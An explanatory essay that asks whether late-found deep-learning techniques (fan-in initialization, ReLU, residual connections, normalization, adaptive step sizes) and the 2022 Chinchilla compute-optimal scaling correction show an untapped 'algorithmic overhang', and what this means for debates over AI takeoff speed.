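# Late algorithmic discoveries and sudden efficiency gains as evidence of an algorithmic overhang in AI

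## What an algorithmic overhang is and how a late discovery could reveal one

Modern AI systems are neural networks, programs with large numbers of adjustable values, called parameters, which a training procedure tunes on examples. Much of the field's progress has come from bigger computers, and some has come from better methods, including some that take very little code. Each unit in a neural network adds up its inputs and passes the sum through a fixed function. Researchers have trained multi-layer networks since the 1980s, and for decades this function was usually a smooth S-shaped curve. Around 2010 they began to replace the curve with the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. The change takes one line of code and only school arithmetic, and it made networks with many layers much easier to train.

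Some researchers see a larger pattern in such cases. If an improvement this simple could go unused for decades, others just as valuable may be unused today. An algorithmic overhang is a stock of undiscovered or unused techniques that would make AI much more capable or much cheaper on existing hardware and data. The idea matters most to forecasts in which AI systems take over AI research. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, describes that research in *From AGI to Superintelligence* (2024) as a fairly simple loop of reading papers, thinking up ideas, running experiments and repeating, which can all be done without a physical laboratory. Automated researchers could make AI much better in a short time if the overhang were large, but would soon run out of improvements if it were small.

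### Measuring a better method

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) uses the common approximation that training compute is proportional to the number of parameters active at each training step times the number of steps.

A language model assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next in a text. Its loss is its average error on text it did not train on. The error for each word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it. A probability of one half gives an error of 0.69 and a probability of one eighth gives 2.08, so a lower loss is better. Some papers call this log-perplexity. A base model is a language model that has completed pretraining, the first stage of training on text, but has not been trained further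 to follow instructions or solve problems.

If method A needs 3 × 10^21 FLOP to reach a certain loss and method B needs 10^21, method B has a compute-equivalent gain of 3. Davidson and colleagues (2023) introduced this measure in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, for improvements that developers add to a model after its main training. They search published results for a smaller model with the improvement that beats a larger model without it, check as far as possible that the two share an architecture and a training method, and divide the larger model's training compute by the smaller model's. Because the smaller model performs better, the true gain is at least as large as this ratio. When results exist for several model sizes, they can estimate the gain directly by fitting a curve to performance against compute.

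The efficiency gain from a new method can depend on the compute budget. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, therefore write the gain as a function f(C), where the new method needs compute C/f(C) to match the old method with compute C. In the example, f(3 × 10^21) is 3, and at a hundred times that budget the gain might still be 3 or it might be 30. A technique is scale-dependent if its gain changes with the compute budget.

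A fall in the price of training a model can combine algorithmic gains with cheaper hardware, better data and better engineering. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes breaks down one example. OpenAI spent about $43,000 in 2019 to train the language model GPT-2. Nanochat, a small program by Andrej Karpathy, can now train a model that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes guesses that this drop combines a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 8 from better training data, 5 from better learning algorithms, and 2.5 from engineering that gets more out of the chips. If his guesses are right, better learning algorithms account for only a small part of the drop.

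Some advances are hard to express as efficiency gains. Byrnes gives training models to reason at length or to handle images as examples. A commenter objected that a small model with such training can match a much larger base model without it, which gives a ratio of compute. That works only for tasks the larger base model can do. When a technique makes a new task possible, no amount of compute would let the old method do it, so there is no ratio.

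### Overhangs of hardware and of algorithms

An algorithmic overhang is a supply of better software that is still undiscovered or unused. It differs from a hardware overhang, which is a surplus of computers that lack the software to make use of them. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) gives the standard account, in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems exists before the software does, so many more systems soon follow the first.

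The term "algorithmic overhang" has never been used consistently. *We are in an Algorithmic Overhang*, a 2021 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argued that present neural networks learn too inefficiently from data to outdo the human brain in every domain, however large they grow. It claimed that the brain runs a radically different learning algorithm, which could be described in a handful of scientific papers and would be running at scale on ordinary chips within ten years of publication. When asked how confident they were, the author said "at least 10%".

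A commenter pointed out that Byrnes had just used "hardware overhang" for the same situation, powerful hardware and inadequate algorithms. The commenter wrote that either term was defensible but not both, since people evidently disagree about whether the word before "overhang" names what is in surplus or what is in short supply. The author agreed and accepted the clumsier "hardware-ahead-of-algorithms overhang". LessWrong's wiki entry *Computing Overhang* adds to the confusion, since it covers new algorithms that exploit existing computers far more efficiently than before, which is very nearly an algorithmic overhang as defined here.

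*Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), by the LessWrong user hippke, has the same problem with its title but gives a clear illustration. In 1997 the IBM supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. The 2020 version of the chess program Stockfish reaches Deep Blue's level on a personal computer from 1994. So ordinary desktop computers in 1994 were capable of world-class chess, but nobody had the program. It is less clear whether anybody could have developed it then, because Stockfish's developers tuned it with far more computing power than any chess programmer had in 1994.

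### From a late discovery to a stock of undiscovered ones

The argument for an overhang has the same problem. Its premises are that a technique came late, that people could have found it earlier, and that such cases are common. Its conclusion is that many techniques within reach today remain unfound. One can make the same argument from a sudden fall in the cost of AI by replacing "the idea came late" with "cheaper methods were there all along".

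It is hard to show from examples that late discoveries are common, because people remember the striking delays and nobody keeps a list of inventions that came on time. Byrnes, who believes that a very important discovery has yet to be made, concedes in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that highly profitable technologies rarely see sudden breakthroughs that could have happened many years before. He lists as exceptions wheels on suitcases, the original Bitcoin, an unusually shaped baseball bat from 2025 and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. Inferring an overhang in AI from past delays also assumes that researchers still overlook ideas as often as they used to, although the field now has far more people and money.

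Most of the weight, though, rests on the claim that people could have found the technique earlier. Almost anything looks findable in hindsight, so the claim needs a test. Four things must have been true at the earlier date:

- Researchers could express the technique in the terms they had.
- They could test it with the compute and data of the time.
- At that scale, the test would have shown a visible benefit.
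- Trying it was worth someone's while.

A delay is a case of compute gating if there was too little compute to test the technique or reveal its benefit. If something else was missing, such as a dataset, software or an earlier technique, it is a case of a missing prerequisite. Neither kind of delay is much evidence of an overhang. A technique that became testable in 2005 and appeared in 2006 was part of the overhang for one year, even if someone could have written it down in 1970.

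The argument depends on cases of neglect, where a technique was testable and useful but nobody tried it, or somebody did and nobody took up the result. The condition about incentives differs from the others here, because a technique could have worked and still offered no career, grant or product to the person who tried it. People had good reason to leave such a technique alone, but it was still available. Cheap automated research would change whether it was worth trying, even if the technique itself stayed the same.

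A short technique may also be hard to find. Byrnes mentions causal inference, the theory of drawing conclusions about cause and effect from data, which confused people for decades until Judea Pearl and others gave it a simple framework. Techniques like that do belong to a stock, but the small number of lines they take is a poor guide to how long it will take to find the next one.

Whether the conditions are met can depend on which kind of system a term refers to. According to TechCrunch, Noam Brown, who leads research on reasoning at OpenAI, said in 2025 that certain reasoning models could have arrived 20 years earlier if researchers had known the right approach, and called the direction neglected. In their notes to an interview with Brown, Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, the hosts write that reasoning in language models could only have come after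 GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. These claims are compatible if "reasoning" covers several kinds of program. Neglect would have delayed one kind, while reasoning in language models would have had to wait for a missing prerequisite.

The length of a delay also depends on which dates one counts from and to. The first statement of a technique, the first convincing demonstration that it works, and its wide adoption can be decades apart. Suppose someone publishes an idea in 1970, someone else shows in 2005 that it beats the alternatives, and everyone uses it by 2010. Calling the technique forty years late would be true but misleading if the demonstration needed the computers of 2005, because the field would have wasted at most five years. If the demonstration had come in 1975 instead, the same forty years would be mostly neglect, which a careful reader of old papers could have ended. An overhang includes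 both techniques that nobody has stated and published techniques that nobody uses, but finding them takes different kinds of work.

### Two expectations about a crowded field

How many improvements a field is likely to have missed depends on how thoroughly it searches. Byrnes describes two schools of thought. One, which Byrnes vaguely associates with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, holds that people working on a machine learning problem very soon get close to the maximum efficiency their data and hardware allow. The other, for which Byrnes names no proponent, holds that there are a great many possible improvements, which take many thousands of person-years to discover and together increase efficiency by orders of magnitude.

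Christiano set out his position in an online debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). They were debating takeoff, the passage from AI of roughly human ability to superintelligence, which is AI far better than people at practically everything. Yudkowsky imagined a system that starts to work only once somebody tells its builders about batch normalization, a trick that keeps the signals inside a network within a steady range. Christiano replied that this happens to individual projects all the time but not at the state of the art, where projects "have picked the low hanging fruit". In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander explains Christiano's reasoning in commercial terms. If a trivial change would make a company's product ten times better, the company will already have made it.

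Christiano limited the claim by saying that areas with little investment are easier to improve, and that a large laboratory can leap ahead when it enters a field of lone programmers. Christiano explained AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, in this way. Yudkowsky thought these exceptions were common enough to undermine the rule, because technical advances very often come from areas with too little investment for several teams to be trying the same thing. Billions were going into better software when AlphaGo appeared, yet no other team of that size and computing power was building anything like it. Yudkowsky borrowed the investor Peter Thiel's term "secret" for something knowable that few people yet know, and saw no reason to think AI had run out of secrets.

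So the two were partly talking about different parts of the field. A well-funded field can search its centre thoroughly and its edges barely at all, and total spending does not show how the search was distributed. Yudkowsky's secrets also differ somewhat from the second school's stock of improvements, since one large secret would be enough for his argument, while the second school counts on many improvements. Twenty-five successive 1.2-fold gains multiply to about 95-fold if each keeps its full value alongside the others. An ablation, an experiment that removes or reverts one component to measure what it contributes, cannot establish that on its own.

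Byrnes quotes a 2018 thought experiment by Christiano. Suppose twenty good graduate students from 1990 were given a big budget and the software tools, hardware and data of 2017, but none of the later ideas about AI. Christiano found it plausible that in three years, or sixty person-years of work, they would nearly match the best results of 2017 in supervised learning (learning from labelled examples) and reinforcement learning (learning from rewards). This would mean that the ideas were fairly easy to find once the tools, hardware, data and funding were available. If so, most late techniques were delayed by compute gating or missing prerequisites. Nobody can run the experiment, and Christiano offered the claim as a guess.

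Byrnes takes the first side too, but makes an exception for changes of paradigm, which Christiano does not. Byrnes estimates that the core learning algorithm of language models has become less than ten times more efficient since 2018, leaving aside the switch to the Transformer, the network design they all use. Commenters listed many newer techniques that the estimate might miss. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, whom Byrnes quotes, wrote in 2025 that every leading company regularly finds efficiency gains, many of about 1.2 times, some of 2 times and occasionally one of 10 times. Byrnes suspects that figures like these count some hardware progress twice, but admits to having no experience of training language models.

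Byrnes, though of the first school, expects a very sudden takeoff, whereas Christiano expects a gradual one. Byrnes argues that the human brain proves that a much better kind of learning algorithm exists, and that once someone finds it, people will get close to its ceiling as quickly as they always do. Byrnes estimates that getting from the new paradigm's first impressive results to superintelligence will take 0 to 30 person-years of work and two years or less. By the definition used here, Byrnes believes in an enormous overhang that consists mainly of one undiscovered kind of algorithm. Christiano's answer, in the 2021 debate, was that a weaker version would come first, and that if some system can improve itself explosively in a day, one from years earlier could have done it in a month. Byrnes replies that a gradual path needs some bottleneck that is slow to remove, and sees none.

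The size of the stock therefore does not determine the speed of takeoff. Capability can jump after only a few improvements if someone completes them within months, or climb slowly through many if each takes years. Limited hardware may also slow progress, even when many improvements can be completed quickly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme model in which better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough training compute to exploit them. With compute fixed at T, capability in that model stops rising at T², however good the algorithms become.

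## Training tricks for deep networks and when each could have been found

ReLU is one of several small changes that made it practical to train networks with many layers. The others are a rule for choosing the starting weights, connections that skip layers, normalization of the signals inside the network, and step sizes that adjust during training. Each takes a few lines of code, and in hindsight each looks like something a competent programmer would have tried early on.

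Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss smaller starting weights, ReLU and self-adjusting steps in *“Obvious” Insights Take Time* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They date smaller starting weights to six decades after neural networks were first proposed in 1943, and self-adjusting steps to 2012. From these examples they conclude that researchers can go decades without finding a simple solution to a problem they care about, and that nobody should count on them finding one within two years.

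They use the lesson to argue that the solutions that would make superintelligence safe may also come late, even if those solutions turn out to be simple. The reason a solution is late hardly matters for that argument, but the case for an overhang depends on it.

### Why deep networks failed to train

The adjustable values in a network are mostly weights, the numbers by which each unit multiplies its inputs before adding them up. In training by gradient descent, the program calculates a gradient for each weight, which is how much the error would change if that weight changed slightly, and then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. Backpropagation, the usual way to calculate the gradients, starts from the error at the output and works backward one layer at a time. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, people first discussed this use of calculus in 1962 and first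 applied it to a network with more than one layer in 1967, and a paper co-written by Geoffrey Hinton made it popular in 1986.

Signals going forward and gradients going backward both pass through a long series of multiplications, and such a series easily runs off to zero or to infinity. Czech Technical University in Prague's *Training Deep Models*, a set of lecture slides, derives the forward half. Suppose a unit has n inputs, and that both the inputs and the random starting weights are independent and average zero. Each product of a weight and an input has variance Var(w) × Var(x). The variances of independent terms add, so the unit's sum s has variance

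Var(s) = n × Var(w) × Var(x).

If the unit's fixed function leaves small signals roughly unchanged, this is also the variance of the next layer's input. L layers of equal width therefore multiply the original variance by (n × Var(w))^L. With 1,000 inputs per unit and weights of variance 1, ten layers multiply the variance by 10^30. With weights of standard deviation 0.01, each layer multiplies the variance by 0.1, so ten layers multiply it by 10^-10.

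Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by the slope of the fixed function at every layer. The classic S-shaped curve is the sigmoid, S(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), whose slope is S(x) × (1 − S(x)). The slope is greatest at x = 0, where it is 1/4, and falls towards zero at both ends of the curve. Ten sigmoid layers therefore multiply the gradient by at most (1/4)^10, about 10^−6, not counting the effect of the weights. Larger weights can offset some of this, but they also push units towards the ends of the curve, where the slope is smaller. According to *Sigmoid and Tanh Activations*, Sepp Hochreiter identified this vanishing gradient in a 1991 thesis, and Bengio, Simard and Frasconi analysed it in detail in 1994.

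Within a year of backpropagation becoming popular, its promoters already knew that depth slowed it down. In *Learning sets of filters using back-propagation*, Plaut and Hinton (1987) trained small networks to associate ten pairs of random patterns. Networks with one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) needed an average of 100 sweeps through the examples, those with two needed 160, and those with four needed 373.

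### Scaling the initial weights

If Var(w) = 1/n, where n is the number of inputs, the factor per layer is 1 and the signal keeps its size. In *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, Glorot and Bengio (2010) showed that the backward pass needs the same condition, but with n as the number of outputs. They compromised on Var(w) = 2/(n_in + n_out).

The initialization rule that Glorot and Bengio replaced in 2010 was already close to theirs. It drew weights uniformly from −1/√n to 1/√n, and they call it a commonly used heuristic. A uniform distribution from −a to a has variance a²/3, so under the old rule n × Var(w) was 1/3 and the signal lost two thirds of its variance at every layer. When all layers have the same width, the 2010 rule only widens the old range by a factor of √3.

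They tested the new starting weights on networks with five hidden layers of 1,000 units. The clearest gain came in naming the one or two shapes in a synthetic image. With the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), an S-shaped curve whose slope at the centre is 1, the test error fell from 27.15% to 15.60%. On handwritten digits it fell only from 1.76% to 1.64%. Sigmoid networks got 82.61% of the shapes wrong because their last hidden layer became stuck near zero. Softsign, a curve that flattens out more slowly than tanh, reached 16.27% on the shapes with the old starting weights and 16.06% with the new ones. Either softsign or the new weights fixed most of the problem, and using both added little, so their separate gains can't be multiplied together.

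Researchers were adjusting for a unit's number of inputs, or fan-in, long before 2010. Plaut and Hinton used it to set step sizes. Adding hidden units had raised their network's training time from 212 sweeps to 531, and dividing each weight's step by the fan-in of the unit it fed cut this to 121. LeCun, Boser and colleagues apparently used fan-in to set the range of the initial weights in *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (1989). Karpathy, who rebuilt their digit recognizer in 2022, found a range of 2.4/F in a poor copy of the paper, where F is the fan-in, but guessed that the intended range was 2.4/√F.

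The rule may never have included the square root. *Weight-Initialization Techniques*, a textbook chapter by Reed and Marks (1999), lists the plain 2.4/N as "another commonly cited choice" and derives a range proportional to 1/√N. Dividing by N makes sense if a unit's inputs rise and fall together, since their sum then grows in proportion to N. With 100 independent inputs, N × Var(w) is 1.92 with the root and 0.019 without it, a value that would soon shrink the signal to almost nothing in a deep network. So people had the principle by 1989 and a sound derivation by 1999. That contradicts the claim that nobody invented the trick until about 2003, although the version that also balances the backward pass came later.

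Adoption was slower, and here Yudkowsky and Soares have a better case. Chintala (2014) reported on a Google+ forum that AlexNet, the 2012 image recognition network that set off the boom in deep learning, trained to the same error in 50 passes through the data instead of 90 if its starting weights followed a fan-in rule from 1998. AlexNet had used a fixed standard deviation of 0.01 for these weights, which is right under the rule only for a unit with 10,000 inputs. The rule therefore had a compute-equivalent gain of 1.8 on one of the best-known models in the field, and it had been in print for over a decade. Another researcher, Sander Dieleman, pointed out that Chintala's code left out a factor of √3 from the 1998 rule. Chintala replied that this was a bug, which had stayed in because it worked slightly better.

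Nobody could have run the 2010 demonstration at its full size in 1989. By a rough count, one of Glorot and Bengio's runs took 23,000 times as much arithmetic as the three-day run behind the 1989 digit recognizer, or about 190 years on the same workstation. But a network with five hidden layers of 50 units would have needed less arithmetic per digit than the 1989 network did, and anyone could have measured the shrinking variance without training at all. The difficulty is that the benefit on digits, the obvious task of the time, was about a tenth of a percentage point even in 2010.

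### ReLU

ReLU is the function max(0, x). Its slope is 1 for every positive input, so a gradient passes through active units without shrinking, at any depth. For negative inputs, the output and slope are zero. On average this removes half of the signal's mean square, so the right starting variance for the weights becomes 2/n. Without this correction, only about a thousandth of the mean square would remain after ten ReLU layers. The correction dates from 2015, but Dieleman had already found the same factor by trial and error and mentioned it in the 2014 forum thread.

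The usual candidate for the earliest use of ReLU is Kunihiko Fukushima's 1969 model of vision, whose units output zero below a threshold and a proportional signal above it. However, Fukushima did not train that network by backpropagation, so the problem of vanishing gradients did not arise. By 1987 the obstacle was no longer theoretical. Plaut and Hinton wrote that any input–output function with a bounded derivative would work, a condition that ReLU meets everywhere except at the point where it bends.

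People had sensible reasons to stay with the sigmoid. As Yudkowsky and Soares note, its outputs run smoothly from 0 to 1 and it has useful connections to probability theory. Even when Glorot and Bengio set out in 2010 to learn how the choice of function affects deep networks, the three functions they compared were all smooth S-shaped curves. In 2011, Glorot, Bordes and Bengio made ReLU's reputation with *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*. They found that deep ReLU networks could reach their best performance on large labelled datasets without unsupervised pretraining, a laborious preliminary stage that deep networks had seemed to need since 2006.

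ReLU is therefore the most likely of these techniques to have been neglected. It was easy to write down, took little computation and was compatible with the theory of 1987. But Karpathy's reconstruction, described below, suggests that a test in the late 1980s might not have shown any benefit.

### Normalization and residual connections

Good starting weights control the signals only at the start, and the weights then change. Normalization controls the signals throughout training. Batch normalization, which Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced in 2015, takes each unit's values over a batch of examples, subtracts their mean μ and divides by their standard deviation σ:

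y = γ × (x − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β.

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and γ and β are parameters that let the network learn a different scale and centre. Layer normalization, from 2016, uses nearly the same formula but takes the mean and standard deviation over all the units in a layer for a single example. It therefore does not depend on the batch, which suits language models because texts vary in length.

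A residual connection adds the input of a block of layers to its output, so the block computes x + f(x) instead of f(x). The slope becomes 1 + f′(x), so the gradient always has one route back on which every factor is 1. Fleuret traces the idea through two 2015 designs in the lecture slides *Residual networks*. Highway networks came first and computed T × H(x) + (1 − T) × x, where H is an ordinary layer and T is a learned gate between 0 and 1. Starting with the gates nearly closed let signals pass straight through, which made it possible to train networks of up to 100 layers. ResNet, by Kaiming He and colleagues, then dropped the gate and used the plain sum x + f(x).

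The ResNet results that Fleuret reproduces come from ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. Both the plain and the residual networks used batch normalization and had the same number of parameters.

| Depth | Error without shortcuts | Error with shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| 18 layers | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 layers | 28.54% | 25.03% |

At 18 layers, the shortcuts made almost no difference to the final error. At 34 layers, they reduced it by 3.5 percentage points. Without them, the 34-layer network had a higher error than the 18-layer one, even on the training data, although it could in principle have matched the shallower network by using the same layers and passing the signal unchanged through the rest.

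He and colleagues thought vanishing gradients were an unlikely cause, because they had checked that batch normalization kept the gradients at a healthy size. Residual networks were in use before anyone had a settled explanation of why they worked. Fleuret gives two later explanations. The first, from 2016, treats a residual network as many paths, of which only the short ones carry useful gradients during training. The second, from 2017, is that the gradients for similar inputs stop resembling each other in a deep plain network, so a step that helps with one example won't reliably help with the next.

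Connections that skip layers were not new in 2015. Plaut and Hinton allowed them in their general description of a network, and in 1988 Kevin Lang and Michael Witbrock connected each layer to all the later ones in a network that learned to tell two intertwined spirals apart. Those connections had trainable weights, though, so they did not guarantee that a signal could pass through unchanged. Removing the weights is conceptually simple, but the benefit appeared only somewhere between 18 and 34 layers, and the 34-layer networks needed 3.6 billion operations for each image, over 50,000 times the count for the 1989 digit recognizer. At least for image recognition, the discovery was therefore gated almost entirely by compute.

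### Adaptive step sizes

In plain gradient descent, a weight's step is its gradient g times a constant ε, the learning rate, so a weight with tiny gradients hardly moves. Momentum adds a fraction α of the previous step to each new one. If the gradient stays the same, the steps build up to ε × g/(1 − α), which is 20 times the plain step when α is 0.95. Plaut and Hinton used that value in 1987 and cited a similar method from 1967 by Shun'ichi Amari.

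Yudkowsky and Soares describe a trick, which they date to 2012, of taking larger steps when tiny gradients keep pointing the same way. Momentum fits that description, but Rprop, a method from 1993, fits it better. Rprop uses only the gradient's sign, not its size. Each weight has its own step size, which grows by a factor of 1.2 each time the sign stays the same and halves when the sign flips.

Hinton proposed RMSProp in 2012. It keeps a running average v of the square of each weight's gradient g, and takes a step of ε × g/√v. If the gradient stays at 0.001, v settles at 0.000001 and the step is ε, the same as for a constant gradient of 1,000. Adam, from 2014, combines this with momentum and became the usual default.

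RMSProp did make one important improvement on Rprop by working with small random batches of data. Rprop needs gradients calculated over the whole dataset, because the sign of a gradient can flip by chance in a small batch. RMSProp replaced it once datasets grew too large to process in full before every step, so the newer method was not badly needed for much of the time between 1993 and 2012. Separate step sizes for each weight are older still. The 1989 digit recognizer set them from an estimate of how sharply the error curved along each weight. Karpathy left that method out of the reconstruction, partly because, according to the original paper, it was not thought to speed up learning very much.

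### The dates side by side

The years of adoption below are approximate, since no single event marks them.

| Technique | Earliest known statement | First convincing demonstration | Wide adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights scaled by fan-in | 1989, LeCun and colleagues | 2010, Glorot and Bengio | Textbook practice by 1999, but missing from some leading networks until about 2014 |
| ReLU | 1969, Fukushima | 2011, Glorot and colleagues | About 2012 |
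| Residual connections | 1988, Lang and Witbrock, with trainable weights | 2015, highway networks and ResNet | About 2016 |
| Batch normalization | 2015, Ioffe and Szegedy | 2015, the same paper | 2015–2016 |
| Layer normalization | 2016 | 2016 | From 2017, with the Transformer |
| Adaptive step sizes | 1989, LeCun and colleagues | 1993 on whole datasets, 2012–2014 on small batches | About 2015 |

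These delays should be counted from 1986 rather than 1943, because the tricks solve problems that arise when people train networks of several layers by gradient descent, and few people did that before 1986. Counted this way, fan-in scaling and individual step sizes each took at most three years to appear in some form. The balanced initialization rule took 24 years, ReLU's success 25, and batch normalization and ResNet 29 each. Neural networks were out of fashion for much of that time, so few people were looking for such tricks.

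Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that nobody in the twentieth century knew how to make gradient descent work with several layers is also too strong, since the 1989 digit recognizer had four. The claim is much closer to the truth for ten layers. Their point about adoption holds up best, because the fan-in rule had been in textbooks for fifteen years and people were still missing a 1.8-fold gain.

### Karpathy's reconstruction of the 1989 digit recognizer

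Trying a technique on an old network can show whether it would have helped earlier. Karpathy did this in 2022 with the network of LeCun and colleagues, which he believes to be the earliest real-world use of a network trained end to end by backpropagation. It had 9,760 parameters and learned from 7,291 greyscale images of digits, each 16 pixels square. Training took 23 passes through the data, which lasted three days on the original workstation and about 90 seconds on a 2022 laptop.

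The original images seem to be lost, so Karpathy made substitutes by shrinking digits from MNIST, a larger and later collection. The original network misclassified 102 of its 2,007 test images, and his copy misclassified 82 of the substitutes. He then added modern techniques one at a time, keeping each earlier change.

| Change, in order | Passes | Test errors out of 2,007 |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the 1989 network | 23 | 82 |
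| Cross-entropy loss in place of squared error | 23 | 87 |
| AdamW, a variant of Adam, in place of plain gradient descent | 23 | 72 |
| Training images shifted at random by up to one pixel | 60 | 43 |
| Dropout, with ReLU in place of tanh | 80 | 32 |

Cross-entropy, the log-probability error that language models also use, let the network fit its training images perfectly but did not help on new ones. AdamW also added a little weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero to discourage memorizing. Dropout also discourages memorizing, by switching off a random share of units at each step, here a quarter of the inputs to one layer. It works poorly with tanh, so Karpathy introduced ReLU at that stage.

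Together, the changes reduced errors by about 60% but made training take nearly four times as long, which would have been almost 12 days on the 1989 workstation. The largest single drop came from shifting the images, which belongs to none of the families of tricks discussed above. Adding only ReLU or only extra training passes to the original network gave no substantial gain. Because longer training did not let the old method catch up, a compute-equivalent gain cannot be calculated for that network.

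More data helped too. With 50,000 training images, the old method made 54 errors and the modern one made 24. Karpathy then ran out of easy improvements. Weight normalization did little, and a miniature Transformer did worse than the original design. He thinks that residual connections and batch or layer normalization matter only in much larger networks, and that someone sent back to 1989 would soon have needed a bigger computer to make further progress.

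The experiment is good evidence that some useful techniques could have been used on 1989 hardware, because a fall from 82 errors to 32 is too large to be luck. Chance alone would move a count of 82 errors by about nine in either direction, and Karpathy reports a single result for each setting, so the smaller changes, from 82 to 87 and then to 72, may mean little. He also reports no separate set of images for choosing the settings, which could have made the final score look better than it should. Evidently, either the substitute digits were somewhat easier than the originals or the copy was somewhat better than the 1989 network, and nobody can now tell which.

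ReLU's failure here also needs careful interpretation. It replaced tanh, which suffers less from vanishing gradients than the sigmoid does, and the problem was small anyway in a network with only four layers. The result is consistent with ReLU being a scale-dependent technique that helps more in deeper networks, but one small network cannot show at what depth the benefit begins. Someone training an eight-layer network in 1995 might have found that benefit.

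The experiment also can't show how hard the search would have been. Karpathy knew from three decades of other people's work which few changes to try, and he could see the result of each within minutes. In 1989, each run would have taken almost 12 days, so a researcher with one workstation could have tried about thirty changes in a year.

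## The balance of model size and training data, corrected in 2022

In 2022, researchers at DeepMind trained a much better language model with nearly the same design and the same amount of compute as an earlier one. Unlike the tricks for training deep networks, which changed the network or its training procedure, this improvement came mainly from making the model smaller and training it on more text. The mistake they corrected was only two years old. It is unusually well documented because other researchers later repeated the original experiments and identified what caused the error.

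A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a large model that sees little text and a small one that sees a lot. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, and calculating the gradients takes about twice as much work again. That makes six operations, so training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about

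C ≈ 6ND

FLOP. With C fixed, doubling the size of the model means halving the text.

### Deriving the best split

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, described the loss with the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from limited text. Researchers estimate the positive constants A, B, α and β by training many models of different sizes for different lengths of time.

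To find the best split, replace D with C/(6N), so that N is the only unknown:

L = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β.

As N grows, the second term falls and the third rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

At this point, making the model 1% larger lowers the loss by as much as the matching 1% cut in text raises it. Solving for N and D gives

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

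If α and β are equal, both exponents are 1/2, and a developer with 100 times more compute should train a model ten times larger on ten times more text. The exponents matter more as compute grows. When compute grows a thousandfold, an exponent of 0.50 makes the model 32 times larger, and an exponent of 0.73 makes it 155 times larger.

### The recipes of 2020 and 2022

The exponent of 0.73 comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Working mostly at OpenAI, they trained Transformers with as few as 768 parameters and as many as 1.5 billion, and found that the best model size N grew with compute C as C^0.73, while the best amount of training data D grew only as C^0.27. By this rule, a developer with ten times more compute should make the model about 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times more text. "Big models may be more important than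 big data," they wrote. Large models reached any given loss on fewer tokens than small ones did, so it seemed best to train a very large model and stop early.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the exponent for N in three ways:

- They overlaid all the training curves and noted which model had the lowest loss at each amount of compute. This gave 0.50.
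- They fixed nine budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP, trained models of many sizes on each, and located the size with the lowest loss. This gave 0.49.
- They fitted the loss formula to the results. This gave 0.46.

Model size and training data should therefore grow at about the same rate. The usual rule of thumb, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats, is 20 training tokens per parameter.

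### Gopher and Chinchilla

DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, or about one token per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their result by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The 6ND approximation gives a training compute of 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP for Gopher and 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP for Chinchilla.

The loss formula shows where Gopher fell short. Hoffmann and colleagues published the constants E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt by the research organisation Epoch AI, reconstructed part of their data and disputed these estimates and their confidence intervals. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) quotes the corrected constants as E = 1.817, A = 482.0, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. Rounding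 makes some rows of the table add up to slightly less than the total.

| Constants | Model | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited text | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | Gopher | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.993 |
| Published | Chinchilla | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |
| Corrected | Gopher | 0.050 | 0.132 | 1.999 |
| Corrected | Chinchilla | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |

With either set of constants, Gopher's shortage of training text adds far more to its predicted loss than its limited size does. The correction reduces Chinchilla's advantage from 0.057 to 0.026. The published constants put the best model for this budget at about 40 billion parameters, well below the 70 billion that the other two methods supported. The corrected constants resolve this discrepancy, giving an exponent of 0.51 and a best size of 67 billion.

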